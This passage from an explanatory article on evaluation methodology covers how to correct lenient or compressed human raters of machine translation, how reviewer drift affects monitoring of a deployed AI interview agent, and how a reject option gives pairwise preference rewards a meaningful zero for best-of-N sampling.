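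Near the top of the scale, the moderated formula corrects less for severe panels than for lenient ones. With a cut of 4.6, the simple shift requires a raw score of 4.3 from a system whose panel is 0.3 too severe and 4.9 from one whose panel is 0.3 too lenient. The moderated formula requires 4.46 and 4.89. It therefore removes almost all of the advantage of a lenient panel but only about half of the disadvantage of a severe one. Licht and colleagues wanted to avoid overstating quality near the top, which is sensible for a launch. But a developer could also do that by raising the cut, which would treat all languages alike.

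### Which languages would pass

Licht and colleagues tested the corrections on 14 languages, translating both into and out of English. They didn't publish a cut score, so 4.6 is only an illustration. It is a demanding one, since human translations averaged just 4.687. These are the five languages whose raw scores for translation into English exceed it:

| Language | Raw score | Shift from calibration set | Shift from human translations | Both fixed points |
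|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Slovenian | 4.88 | 4.47 | 4.57 | 4.56 |
| Bosnian | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.49 | 4.52 |
| Arabic | 4.62 | 4.58 | 4.40 | 4.43 |
| Portuguese | 4.61 | 4.65 | 4.51 | 4.53 |
| **Languages that pass** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

When the calibration set is used to correct the scores, Slovenian and Arabic fail. Slovenian loses 0.41 points because its panel was lenient, while Arabic loses only 0.04 but was already near the cut. The correction raises Bulgarian from 3.70 to 4.19, which would move it from a fail to a pass if the cut were 4.

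The choice of fixed point matters as much as whether to correct the scores. Bosnian has the best score of any language when scores are shifted using the calibration set, but it fails when the human translations are the reference. Its panel gave the calibration set almost exactly the agreed scores, but gave human translations about 4.95, well above the average for all panels.

### What the correlations can show

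No one knows the true quality of these 14 systems, so Licht and colleagues relied on indirect checks. They expected Portuguese to do well because it is close to English and has 57 million sentence pairs of training data. After the shift, it does rank above Hindi and Arabic for translation into English, but Bosnian ranks higher still with only 14 million pairs.

BLEU is an automatic measure of how much a translation overlaps with a human one. Across both translation directions, its correlation with the raters' scores was 0.797 for raw scores, 0.854 after the shift from the calibration set, and 0.839 with two fixed points. This is reasonable evidence that the shift made scores more comparable across languages.

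The correlation with BLEU is much weaker evidence that a corrected score of 4.6 means what a developer wants it to mean. If we subtract 0.2 from every corrected score, the correlation is still 0.854, but no language passes for translation into English. Licht and colleagues also call BLEU scores "notoriously meaningless", since they depend on how literal the human translation is and tend to be lower for languages with complex word forms.

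The gain is also uncertain because it comes from 28 system scores. With 28 scores, a correlation of 0.797 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.90. The difference between the raw and corrected correlations is probably more precise, because both come from the same systems. But Licht and colleagues chose between corrections partly by these correlations, which tends to overstate the gain from the one chosen.

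### Why a shift can't undo compression

Correcting a panel's leniency leaves its scores compressed, as with rater B. Suppose a panel gives a 3 to translations with an agreed score of 1, a 5 to those with an agreed score of 5, and evenly spaced scores in between. It averages 4 on the calibration set, so a is −1.

| Agreed score | Panel's score | After simple shift | After moderated shift | After slope correction, 2x − 5 |
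|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

With a cut of 4.6, a flawless system now fails. The moderated shift doesn't help much, and only the slope restores the agreed scores.

If a panel's scores rise by m points for each point of agreed score, the simple shift turns an agreed score of t into 3 + m(t − 3). This is correct at 3, the average of the calibration set, but the error grows towards either end of the scale. If the human translations were equally good in every language, the published scores would imply an m of about 0.83 for the Urdu panel and 1.14 for the Bosnian panel for translations into English. At an agreed score of 4.6, the shift would then leave Urdu about 0.27 points too low and Bosnian 0.23 too high. These panels were much less compressed than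 rater B, whose slope was a third of rater A's, but the errors are still large enough to change a launch decision.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers developed a similar method for people who use the same answer scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) compared how much say people in China and Mexico reported having in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election.

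Respondents also rated several fictional people in short descriptions called anchoring vignettes (unrelated to the anchoring effect). In one, Moses lacks clean drinking water, can't vote, and feels that no one in the government cares. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say in government below his. When King and colleagues compared each person's self-rating with their vignette ratings, the order of the two countries reversed.

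The simplest version of the method records only whether each person rated themselves below, equal to or above each vignette. Rater B's cut score in the opening example came from a similar comparison with an output that experts had placed exactly at the standard. This works as long as the rater gives lower scores to outputs that are worse than that one.

With two vignettes, a formula can also place a rating between them:

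position = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁),

where y is the rating to correct and z₁ and z₂ are the same person's ratings of the lower and higher vignettes. Take rater B from the opening example and two calibration items with qualities of 20 and 80. B gives them 5.4 and 6.6, and gives an output of unknown quality a 6.2. The output is two thirds of the way from the lower item to the higher one, so its quality is 60, which is correct. In whole numbers, B's ratings are 5, 7 and 6, and the estimate is 50.

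If B gave both items a 6, the formula would divide by zero. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* explains that respondents sometimes give two vignettes the same rating or put them in the wrong order.

King and colleagues could check a correction against a physical test, which the translation team could not do. In surveys about eyesight, uncorrected answers showed almost no difference between China and Slovakia. An eye chart showed that the Slovak respondents saw better, and the vignette-corrected answers also indicated this.

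### Choosing the spread of calibration items

The best spread of quality among the calibration items depends on whether a team needs a shift, a slope or a curve to correct its raters' scores. A shift is most accurate at the items' average quality, so a team that needs only a shift should centre the items on its cut. For a cut of 4.6, 60% of the items could have an agreed score of 5 and the other 40% a score of 4. An average of 3 is better for comparing languages over the whole range of quality, which was one of Licht and colleagues' aims.

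A slope requires items that are far apart. Its standard error is approximately

s / (d√n),

where s is the noise in the panel's scores, d is the standard deviation of the items' agreed scores and n is the number of items. An even spread from 1 to 5 has a d of about 1.41. If half the items are 4s and half are 5s, d is only 0.5, and the team needs eight times as many items to estimate the slope equally well.

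Items at only two levels can't show a curve in how a panel uses the scale, because a straight line fits any two points. For example, a panel might separate 1s from 3s clearly but give a 5 to everything better than a 3, which a team would notice only with items at several levels. Some items should lie between the ends of the scale, because in the listening tests, reference samples at both ends didn't stop scores in the middle from moving. Licht and colleagues had 200 items at each of five scores, enough to estimate a separate correction at each level, but their preferred method uses only the average.

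Vignette researchers give similar advice. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, recommends spacing vignettes evenly through the range of answers, with extra ones where precision matters most. Extreme vignettes add little. For example, almost everyone is less mobile than a person who can run 500 miles in a day. For a launch decision, this suggests a wide spread with more items near the cut. A project on surgical training, described in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), did nearly the opposite. Two people checked a language model's scores on five items for each aspect of quality, two with high scores, two with low scores and only one in the middle. Such a set can reveal compression but gives little information about a cut near 3.

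Correcting ratings with a slope estimated from too few items can make them less accurate. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted slopes and shifts to correct language models' ratings of answers, using items that people had also rated. With fewer than about 40 to 80 items, the corrected scores matched human scores less well than the uncorrected ones did. Those models tracked human judgment very poorly, so the threshold may well be lower for skilled people. The same problem applies to human raters, though, because a slope fitted to a few noisy ratings partly reflects the noise.

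### The same raters on a different task

King and colleagues' method depends on two assumptions, and so does a calibration set. The first, response consistency, is that each person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the actual rating task. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each vignette in the same way, apart from random error.

The first assumption may not hold, because raters compare two English sentences on the calibration set but sentences in two languages in the real task. Licht and colleagues call this "a fair objection" but assume that raters apply the same standards to both tasks.

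Some of their own results count against this. Raters who compared English translations with an English reference had trouble telling human translations from those of the better machine system, even in cases where raters who saw the original sentence could tell them apart. The overcorrection from large shifts also counts against it, because Licht and colleagues interpret an extreme average on the calibration set as a sign that the panel's ratings there are a poor guide to how it rates translations.

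*Anchoring Vignettes* works out what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose a panel is too lenient by v points on the calibration set and by s points on real translations. The correction subtracts v, leaving an error of s − v. If s and v have the same sign, the correction reduces the error when s is more than half the size of v and increases it when s is less than half.

The Slovenian panel was 0.41 points too lenient on the calibration set. Subtracting 0.41 from its scores for real translations makes them more accurate only if the panel was more than about 0.2 points too lenient on those as well. Slovenian's raw score was 4.88, so its true score is below the launch threshold of 4.6 only if the panel was more than 0.28 points too lenient on real translations, or about two thirds of its leniency on the calibration set. We can't tell from the published results whether it was.

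Licht and colleagues' raters had an English reference for the calibration set but only the original sentence for the real task. A similar difference had a large effect in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), where language models rated answers known to be right or wrong on a scale from 1 to 5. When the models could see the correct answer, right answers averaged 4.90 and wrong ones 1.60. Without it, the averages were 3.91 and 2.32, so the gap shrank from 3.30 points to 1.59. The study set its scale using the ratings made with the correct answer, but the models rated the experimental answers without it. On a straight line from 1.60 to 4.90, a typical right answer rated without the correct answer would appear to be only 70% of the way from wrong to right. The difference may be smaller for people, but they also find errors easier to spot when they have a correct version to compare with.

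The second assumption is probably safer for professional translators with good English than for survey respondents in different countries. But a panel with weaker English might miss a subtle difference between two sentences and appear lenient. In surveys, both assumptions often fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* compared older adults' answers with objective measures of mobility and cognition in eight countries in Africa and Asia. Neither assumption held between countries, and age, sex and education accounted for much of the problem. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, noted that researchers had never formally tested many of the vignettes in use.

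A translation team could test the first assumption by having a few bilingual speakers agree on scores for some real translations in one language. That language's panel would then score both those translations and the English set. If the panel is about equally lenient on both, the English set is a good guide for that language. If not, the difference is the size of the error, though only for that panel.

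### From correcting raters to screening them

Meta applied the moderated correction on a much larger scale in *No Language Left Behind*, with up to 292 raters and 86 translation directions. The rank correlation between human scores and a version of BLEU rose from 0.625 to 0.710. All of the corrections did better than raw scores but none stood out, so correlation was little help in choosing between them, even though the choice can change launch decisions.

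The target also changed slightly, from an agreed score to the average that all the panels gave the calibration set. That average was 3.01, so the team often used 3 instead. If panels everywhere gradually became more lenient, a target based on their average would rise and let more systems pass, while a fixed target of 3 would correct for the change.

Other projects have used parts of the method. *IndicTrans2* (2023), a translation system for 22 Indian languages, used 50 pairs from the set Meta had released, which gives a rougher estimate of each panel's leniency. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), Meta's speech translation model, applied the moderated correction to ratings of meaning but not to ratings of how natural the speech sounded. The naturalness scores are therefore harder to compare between languages, particularly as 14 languages had only one rater per recording.

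*Omnilingual MT* (2026), Meta's translation project for 1,600 languages, chose XSTS partly because it came with a calibration method, but used the calibration items instead to check whether raters had understood the guidelines. Each batch of ratings from a supplier included 20 of these items. The team compared the ratings of these items with reference scores and read the raters' comments. It also sent back any batch in which two raters differed by 2 points or more on much more than 3% of the translations. Automatic checks flagged possibly copied ratings and raters with unusual scores.

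The project extended XSTS to cover formality and consistency within a paragraph. In a comparison on 14 translation directions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 for the new version and 0.57 for the original, though returning batches may have contributed to the higher figure. Such screening can catch a rater who has misunderstood the scale. But a panel that is lenient by a few tenths of a point could easily pass a 20-item check, and its leniency would remain in the final scores.

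## A deployed interview agent: changing reviewers and drifting standards

A calibration set corrects a panel's scores at the time the panel rates it. A company that monitors a deployed system needs corrections that still hold months later, after reviewers have joined, left or changed their habits. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed one such company, micro1, from March to August 2026. Its voice-and-video agent, Zara, conducts tens of thousands of live job interviews a week. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of these interviews in 14 batches.

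Reviewers filled in a checklist covering nine families of problems, such as latency (how slowly the agent responds), frozen video and the structure of the conversation. Each family's score is the share of its items that the agent passed, and the overall index is the average of the nine scores. Reviewers also gave each recording an overall impression score from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session. A recording counted as a failure if its impression score was 6 or below or the reviewer flagged a critical failure.

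Checklist scores clustered at the top of the scale. The median family got full marks in more than 90% of recordings, which could mean that the agent was nearly faultless or that the checklist missed some of its faults. Results from a pre-release version of the agent suggest that the checklist missed some. Between May and early July, that version's average impression score fell from 8.5 to 3.9, far below the failure cut. Its average score on the coherence family fell only from 1.00 to 0.87, and each of the other eight families still averaged at least 0.92. Impression scores for the live agent stayed flat over the same weeks, so a general change in the reviewers' standards probably doesn't explain the fall.

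### How a stricter reviewer hid an improvement

Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each later batch. Reviewer C scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Within the same batches, B's index scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period, which is less than the gap between A and B.

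If B scores half of a batch, the raw mean falls by 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.40, so an improvement of 0.53 looks like one of 0.13. In the actual batches, the adjusted index rose by a similar amount, 0.48, between 9 May, when A last worked alone, and 10 August. B scored 43% of the August batch, which lowered its mean by 0.34, so the raw mean rose by only 0.13 (the figures are rounded).

If B had replaced A completely, the raw index would have fallen by about 0.31 over those three months, even though the agent had improved.

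### Strict about pauses, lenient about failures

B was stricter than A on the checklist but, within the same batches, flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often. B's arrival therefore hid an improvement in the index and exaggerated the fall in the failure rate.

| Measure | Raw change per month | Change per month after adjusting for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist index | +0.002 standard deviations | +0.102 standard deviations |
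| Critical failures | −1.16 percentage points | −0.78 percentage points |
| All failures, including impressions of 6 or below | −1.96 percentage points | −0.97 percentage points |

About half of the apparent fall in all failures came from the change of reviewers. The rest of the two failure trends could be chance. A monthly trend also doesn't show that critical failures, on A's scale, rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in May and then fell to 2.5% in August. If the company had set a limit of 5%, the agent would have failed in May by A's judgment but passed by B's, with a rate of about 4.1%.

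B's severity also varied widely between families. B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower, and the two largely agreed on frozen video. Zhang and Esposito point out that reviewers agree when an item records an event, such as a freeze, and disagree when it requires a judgment of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

Suppose the company corrected B by adding 0.79 standard deviations to every family score. B's latency scores would still be 0.61 too low, and B's scores for conversation structure would now be 0.66 too high. If A and B split a batch evenly, the average latency score would be about 0.3 lower than if A had rated the whole batch, and the average structure score about 0.3 higher. Engineers who work on whatever scores worst could then work on the wrong problem.

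A separate correction for each family fixes the averages, but the company still can't tell whether a single recording is acceptable without knowing how long a pause each reviewer tolerates.

Impression scores could also change when the reviewers changed. Reviewers A and B gave nearly the same scores on average, but C's were 0.88 standard deviations lower than A's. That estimate is rough because it comes from 47 recordings, but if the failure cutoff stayed at 6, hiring more reviewers like C would probably raise the failure rate.

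### What the correction assumes

Like the Rasch model, the correction depends on reviewers overlapping. A and B shared nine batches, but the counts suggest that they split the recordings and seldom or never scored the same ones. The comparison is therefore fair only if the assignment of recordings was unrelated to their difficulty. If B's recordings were 0.20 standard deviations worse than A's, B's true severity would be 0.59, and the correction would make an evenly split batch look 0.10 too good. Random assignment prevents such systematic differences. Having both reviewers score some of the same recordings removes the problem for those recordings.

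The correction also assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant. The gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 standard deviations on 1 June to 0.90 on 29 June, which is more variation than chance would usually produce. If B was unusually lenient on 1 June and A had not changed, correcting B's ratings by the usual 0.79 made that batch look about 0.13 too good. That error may account for part of the largest jump in the adjusted index, a rise of 0.34 between the batches of 21 May and 1 June that no software release explains.

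Zhang and Esposito consider a constant gap a good enough approximation for tracking a trend over months, but a poor one for estimating the level of a single batch. A company with a fixed standard often needs that level to decide whether the current version is acceptable.

If the gap between the reviewers changes, at least one of them has changed, but the gap doesn't show which one. The gap can also stay constant while both become more lenient at the same rate. A's scores rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month. That whole rise could have come from A becoming steadily more lenient, with no improvement in the agent, and the gap would have stayed constant if B had become more lenient at the same rate.

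Support tickets provide some independent evidence that the agent improved. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. Their absolute number didn't fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled between May and September. Reviewers didn't produce these figures, so drift in their standards can't explain them. But candidates' readiness to complain may have changed, so the tickets are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

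### Rater drift in exams

Most research on rater drift comes from exam scoring. Zhang and Esposito cite Congdon and McQueen (2000), on large assessment programmes, and Myford and Wolfe (2009), on monitoring raters over time, as evidence that severity drifts within individual raters. Myford and Wolfe's framework also covers changes in accuracy and in the use of scale categories. Those changes matter because a rater can keep the same average while using less and less of the scale. Language-model graders can also change, for example when a provider updates the model.

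*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency weren't stable, so they were difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one exam to the next. Past data became less useful as raters joined and left. An AI company that uses last year's severity estimates to correct this month's reviews is likely to have the same difficulty.

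Drift doesn't always matter much. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes research, published in 2019, on a large school testing programme. Essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a student's scaled score was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated is a scoring company with an interest in this result, but the result is plausible because a scaled score combines several traits and many questions, so drifts in opposite directions partly cancel. Much less of the drift would cancel for a company with two reviewers and a single cutoff on an overall impression.

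### When failures become rare

A developer who makes failures rarer may cause some drift in reviewers' standards. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who kept seeing equal numbers from both ends judged the last 200 dots almost exactly as they had judged the first 200.

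The category widened even when Levari and colleagues told people in advance that blue dots would become rarer, or asked them to stay consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent participants made the shift smaller but didn't remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer borderline dots blue. In later experiments, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening ones became rare, and to reject ethically ambiguous research proposals when clearly unethical ones became rare.

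Reviewers who judge whether an AI output is a failure could do the same. Suppose a batch of 100 outputs has 20 clear failures and 20 borderline outputs, and a reviewer flags all the clear failures and 5 of the borderline ones. The developer then fixes most of the clear failures.

| Batch | Clear failures | Borderline outputs flagged | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 20 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
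| After the fix, same standard | 4 | 5 of 20 | 9% |
| After the fix, wider category | 4 | 10 of 20 | 14% |

If the reviewer's category widens, the measured failure rate falls by 11 points when it should have fallen by 16. The developer also rejects five outputs that would have passed before.

Range-frequency theory, which explained the shifts in the listening tests, predicts this change too. When there are fewer clear failures, fewer outputs rank below a borderline one, so the borderline output looks worse. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, Mühlbauer repeated the color result in two experiments and found that the theory could predict how large the shift was and when it happened. In another task, people judged how similar colors were without naming any category, and their judgments still changed with the mix of colors. A clearer definition of "failure"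 may therefore not be enough to stop the shift.

Rare targets can also make people less willing to report a target, an older finding from visual search that Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast with category widening. The direction seems to depend largely on what people know. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked medical professionals and novices to pick out blast cells, whose presence in blood is often a sign of leukemia. Partway through, the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%. When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, both groups became less willing to call a cell a blast. Without this feedback, their standards changed little or not at all.

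Feedback can also affect judgments after it stops. Novices who began with feedback kept their cautious standard in the next part of the experiment, although they no longer got feedback and half of the cells were again blasts. The same researchers report that, in the wider literature, categories widen most reliably when people get no feedback, don't know how common the targets are, and have no clear reference standard.

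Experience may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more likely to see fractures in images when fractures were rare, while experts were more likely to see them when fractures were common. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search, found that larger differences in prevalence went with larger shifts in people's standards, and that feedback made these shifts larger.

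These findings suggest that the interview agent's reviewers are more likely to drift when judging overlong pauses than when judging frozen video. Reviewers who never learn whether their flags were right may become too strict as the agent improves. But if the company tells them that failures are now rare, or whether each flag was right, they may start to miss failures. The fall in critical failures from 6.3% to 2.5% could therefore understate or overstate the real improvement, and the scores alone don't show which.

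A possible remedy is to add known failures to each batch so that the share of failures reviewers see stays about the same. In the table's example, adding 20 known failures to the improved batch of 100 would bring the share of clear failures back to 20%. The developer would leave these added failures out when calculating the failure rate. Reviewers would then spend one sixth of their time on outputs the developer already knows are failures.

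### When people score the same item twice

Before treating a changed score as drift, a developer needs to know how much scores change without it. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeat ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers on a 100-point scale. One person saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

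Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical answer ratings at least 15 points apart. The average difference was about 35 points, but this leaves out smaller differences, so it doesn't describe typical repeats. Among 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical items rated by the same person, about 20% differed by at least 15 points. These changes are drift only if they tend to go in one direction. If increases and decreases balance, the rater is inconsistent, but their average standard hasn't changed.

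Hidden repeats can test for drift during normal work. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers judged whether each of 1,000 uses of a turn of phrase common in AI-written papers annoyed them. They worked in two batches, and in each batch 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One researcher gave the same label to 76% of these repeats and the other to 84%. Five repeats changed to "annoying" and four changed from it, so there is little sign of drift within a batch.

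But the second annotator's standard may have shifted between the batches. This person found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with little change within either. The rise could be chance, since the trend across all of this annotator's labels fell just short of statistical significance. The repeats couldn't reveal a shift between batches because each came from the same batch as its original. Detecting one requires repeating some items from the first batch in the second.

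Most of the repeats were also easy cases, because the annotators found only about one use in ten annoying. A developer who wants to know whether a cut score has moved should choose many of the repeats from near the cut, as with calibration items.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also guarded against category widening by keeping some papers from 2019, which rarely contained annoying uses, in the second batch. A change in the mix of papers could have changed how readily the annotators used the label.

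### Telling a changed reviewer from a changed agent

Suppose a reviewer gives impression scores to recordings in March and rescores some of them in August. The recordings are the same, so if their average score changes by more than noise can explain, the reviewer has changed. The difference between the original March scores and the scores for new August recordings reflects changes in both the reviewer and the agent. Subtracting the change in the rescored recordings from this difference leaves the change in the agent, provided that the reviewer's standard has moved equally for old and new recordings.

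| Change in the average score for new recordings | Change for the March recordings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | The agent improved by 0.5 |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | The reviewer became more lenient by 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | The agent improved by 0.5 and the reviewer became stricter by 0.5 |

In the last case, it would look from the raw scores as if nothing had changed. The developer would also have to lower the cut by half a point to keep the original standard. Rescoring could have shown whether A and B became more lenient together, which could not be seen by comparing them with each other.

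Reviewers should rescore the old recordings mixed in with new ones. If they rescore them in a separate session, the mix of good and bad interviews will be different, and a context effect could look like drift or hide real drift.

Measuring drift precisely takes more repeats than a quick check usually includes. If each score has random noise with a standard deviation of s, and a reviewer rescores m recordings, the standard error of the average change is

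s√(2/m).

With noise of one point in each rating, 20 repeats estimate drift with a standard error of about 0.32 points, so a drift of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 200 repeats. A company can spread these over several batches if the drift is slow, or over several reviewers if it only needs to know how the panel has changed on average.

### If reviewers recognise the repeats

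A reviewer who remembers a recording may also remember its score and give it again, which makes the reviewer's standard appear more stable than it is. If a reviewer recognises half of the repeats and copies the old scores, a true drift of 0.4 points shows up as 0.2, and the developer would correct only half of it. Copied scores also make the reviewer look more consistent, so the developer would underestimate the noise in ordinary scores.

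Reviewers may instead realise that an item is a check and score it more carefully than the rest of their work. If they know the score that experts agreed on, they can give that score and remain lenient on everything else. New identifiers help to hide repeats, but reviewers can still recognise a memorable interview. Zamaraeva and colleagues didn't test whether their annotators recognised any repeats.

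Reviewers are less likely to recognize an old recording if a long time passes between the two scorings, or if the developer has a large pool of old recordings and uses each only once or twice. Ordinary recordings are better than spectacular failures, which are easier to remember and usually too far from the cutoff to show whether it has moved.

B joined in May and had never heard the March recordings, so B couldn't have remembered them. In August, the company could have given B a mixture of March and August recordings without dates. B would have judged both sets in the same weeks, so the difference between B's ratings of the two would have measured the agent's improvement even if B's standard had drifted since May. This comparison wouldn't have shown how far A's standard had drifted, and it would have depended on B not knowing which version of the agent was speaking. That may have been hard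 to hide, because an April release changed the software that chose the agent's voice.

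## Choosing between answers: pairwise comparison with an option to reject

The interview agent's two regular reviewers disagreed partly because each had their own idea of what a score meant. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem but has no absolute standard. One way to add a standard is to let labellers reject both answers to a prompt. Another is to compare new answers with calibration items.

### Why comparison avoids compression

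Rater B from the opening example would score answers with qualities of 40 and 60 at 5.8 and 6.2, which both round to 6. If B compares the two answers directly, B still picks the better one, however narrow B's range is.

A language model's scores can also miss many differences that the model can detect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 and also compared them in pairs. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both answers the same score although one was better. When it compared the answers in those pairs directly, it nearly always picked a winner, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

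There is some evidence that people benefit too. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings in both formats and agreed more closely on the pairwise judgments for at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and criterion.

The main drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of judgments it requires. A rater can score 100 outputs with 100 ratings, but comparing every pair would take 4,950 judgments. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, used simulations to look for procedures that give good estimates from a small share of the pairs.

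### The missing zero in the Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually turn choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that a labeller's impression of the answer is r plus random noise. The labeller picks the answer that makes the better impression. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail, then

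P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The model's predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, A wins 73% of the time. The same is true if the rewards are 102 and 101, or −9 and −10. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that adding a constant to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help distinguish these three pairs of rewards, because they fit any set of choices equally well.

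Labellers normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant added to the rewards can differ between prompts. A reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is closer to acceptable. A trained reward model does output specific numbers, but labellers' choices don't determine where zero falls, so a cut score of zero would be arbitrary.

The formula has the same form as the basic Rasch model, except that a second answer replaces the rater's category boundary, which represented the rater's standard.

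The model also measures rewards in units of the labeller's noise. If another labeller's choices are twice as noisy, a reward difference of 1 shrinks to 0.5, and that labeller picks A 62% of the time instead of 73%. Careless labellers can therefore make answers look more alike, much as compressed ratings do, although they still pick the better answer more than half the time.

### Letting the labeller reject both answers

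Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give the labeller a further choice, which is to reject every answer. They borrow the idea from economic models of shoppers, who can always leave without buying anything. Rejection has its own value, C, which is the labeller's threshold for that prompt. The probability of each choice is proportional to e raised to its value:

P(A) = e^r(A) / (e^C + e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

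Now divide the top and bottom by e^C and write R(A) for r(A) − C, the amount by which A exceeds the threshold:

P(A) = e^R(A) / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

P(reject) = 1 / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Dividing the first line by the second leaves e^R(A), so

R(A) = log(P(A) / P(reject)).

The reward is now the log-odds of labellers choosing the answer over rejecting both. Its level is no longer arbitrary, because if we added 100 to both answers' rewards, the model would predict that labellers almost never reject both. If labellers choose A 50% of the time, choose B 20% and reject both 30%, then A scores log(50/30), or +0.51, and B scores log(20/30), or −0.41.

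| Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | +0.51 | −0.41 |
| 25% | 10% | 65% | −0.96 | −1.87 |
| 5% | 2% | 93% | −2.92 | −3.84 |

In every row, labellers who choose an answer pick A five times out of seven. A Bradley–Terry model fitted only to those choices would give the same result for all three rows, but A is above zero only in the first.

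Under the model, half of labellers would accept an answer with a reward of zero if it appeared alone. For A, the share would be 50/(50 + 30), or 62.5%, and for B it would be 40%. A developer who wants nine in ten people to accept an answer should set the cut at log 9, or about 2.2. Rho and Lee also let the threshold vary between prompts, because people may forgive small mistakes in a story that they wouldn't forgive in a factual answer.

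This works only if developers keep the rejections in the data. Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing a dataset in which rejections are very common or very rare. If a developer discarded half of the rejections in the first row, both rewards would rise by log 2, or 0.69, and B's would move from −0.41 to +0.29. Rho and Lee also report that annotators for one public dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, could mark both responses as invalid, but that its creators removed those cases before training.

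### False acceptances when a system samples many answers

Rho and Lee wanted a reliable zero for best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest reward. A larger N gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose every answer to a hard prompt is unacceptable, and the reward model mistakenly puts 2% of them above zero. The chance of a false acceptance is 2% with one answer, but if errors are independent, it rises to 1 − 0.98³², or 48%, with 32 answers.

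They tested this on film reviews from IMDb. They trained a small language model, the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, to write positive reviews, then had it write two continuations for each of 12,000 negative review openings. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations from −1 to 1, and those scoring above zero counted as acceptable.

Rho and Lee simulated the labeller instead of using people. They added random noise to the two scores and to a fixed value of zero for rejection, then recorded whichever was highest. The noise was large compared with the scores, so by their formula the simulated labeller would reject a pair of the worst possible continuations only 58% of the time and a pair of perfect ones 16% of the time. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

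The reward model falsely accepted 104 answers when the system generated one answer per test prompt, and 210 when the system picked the best of 32, even though the picked answers were better on average.

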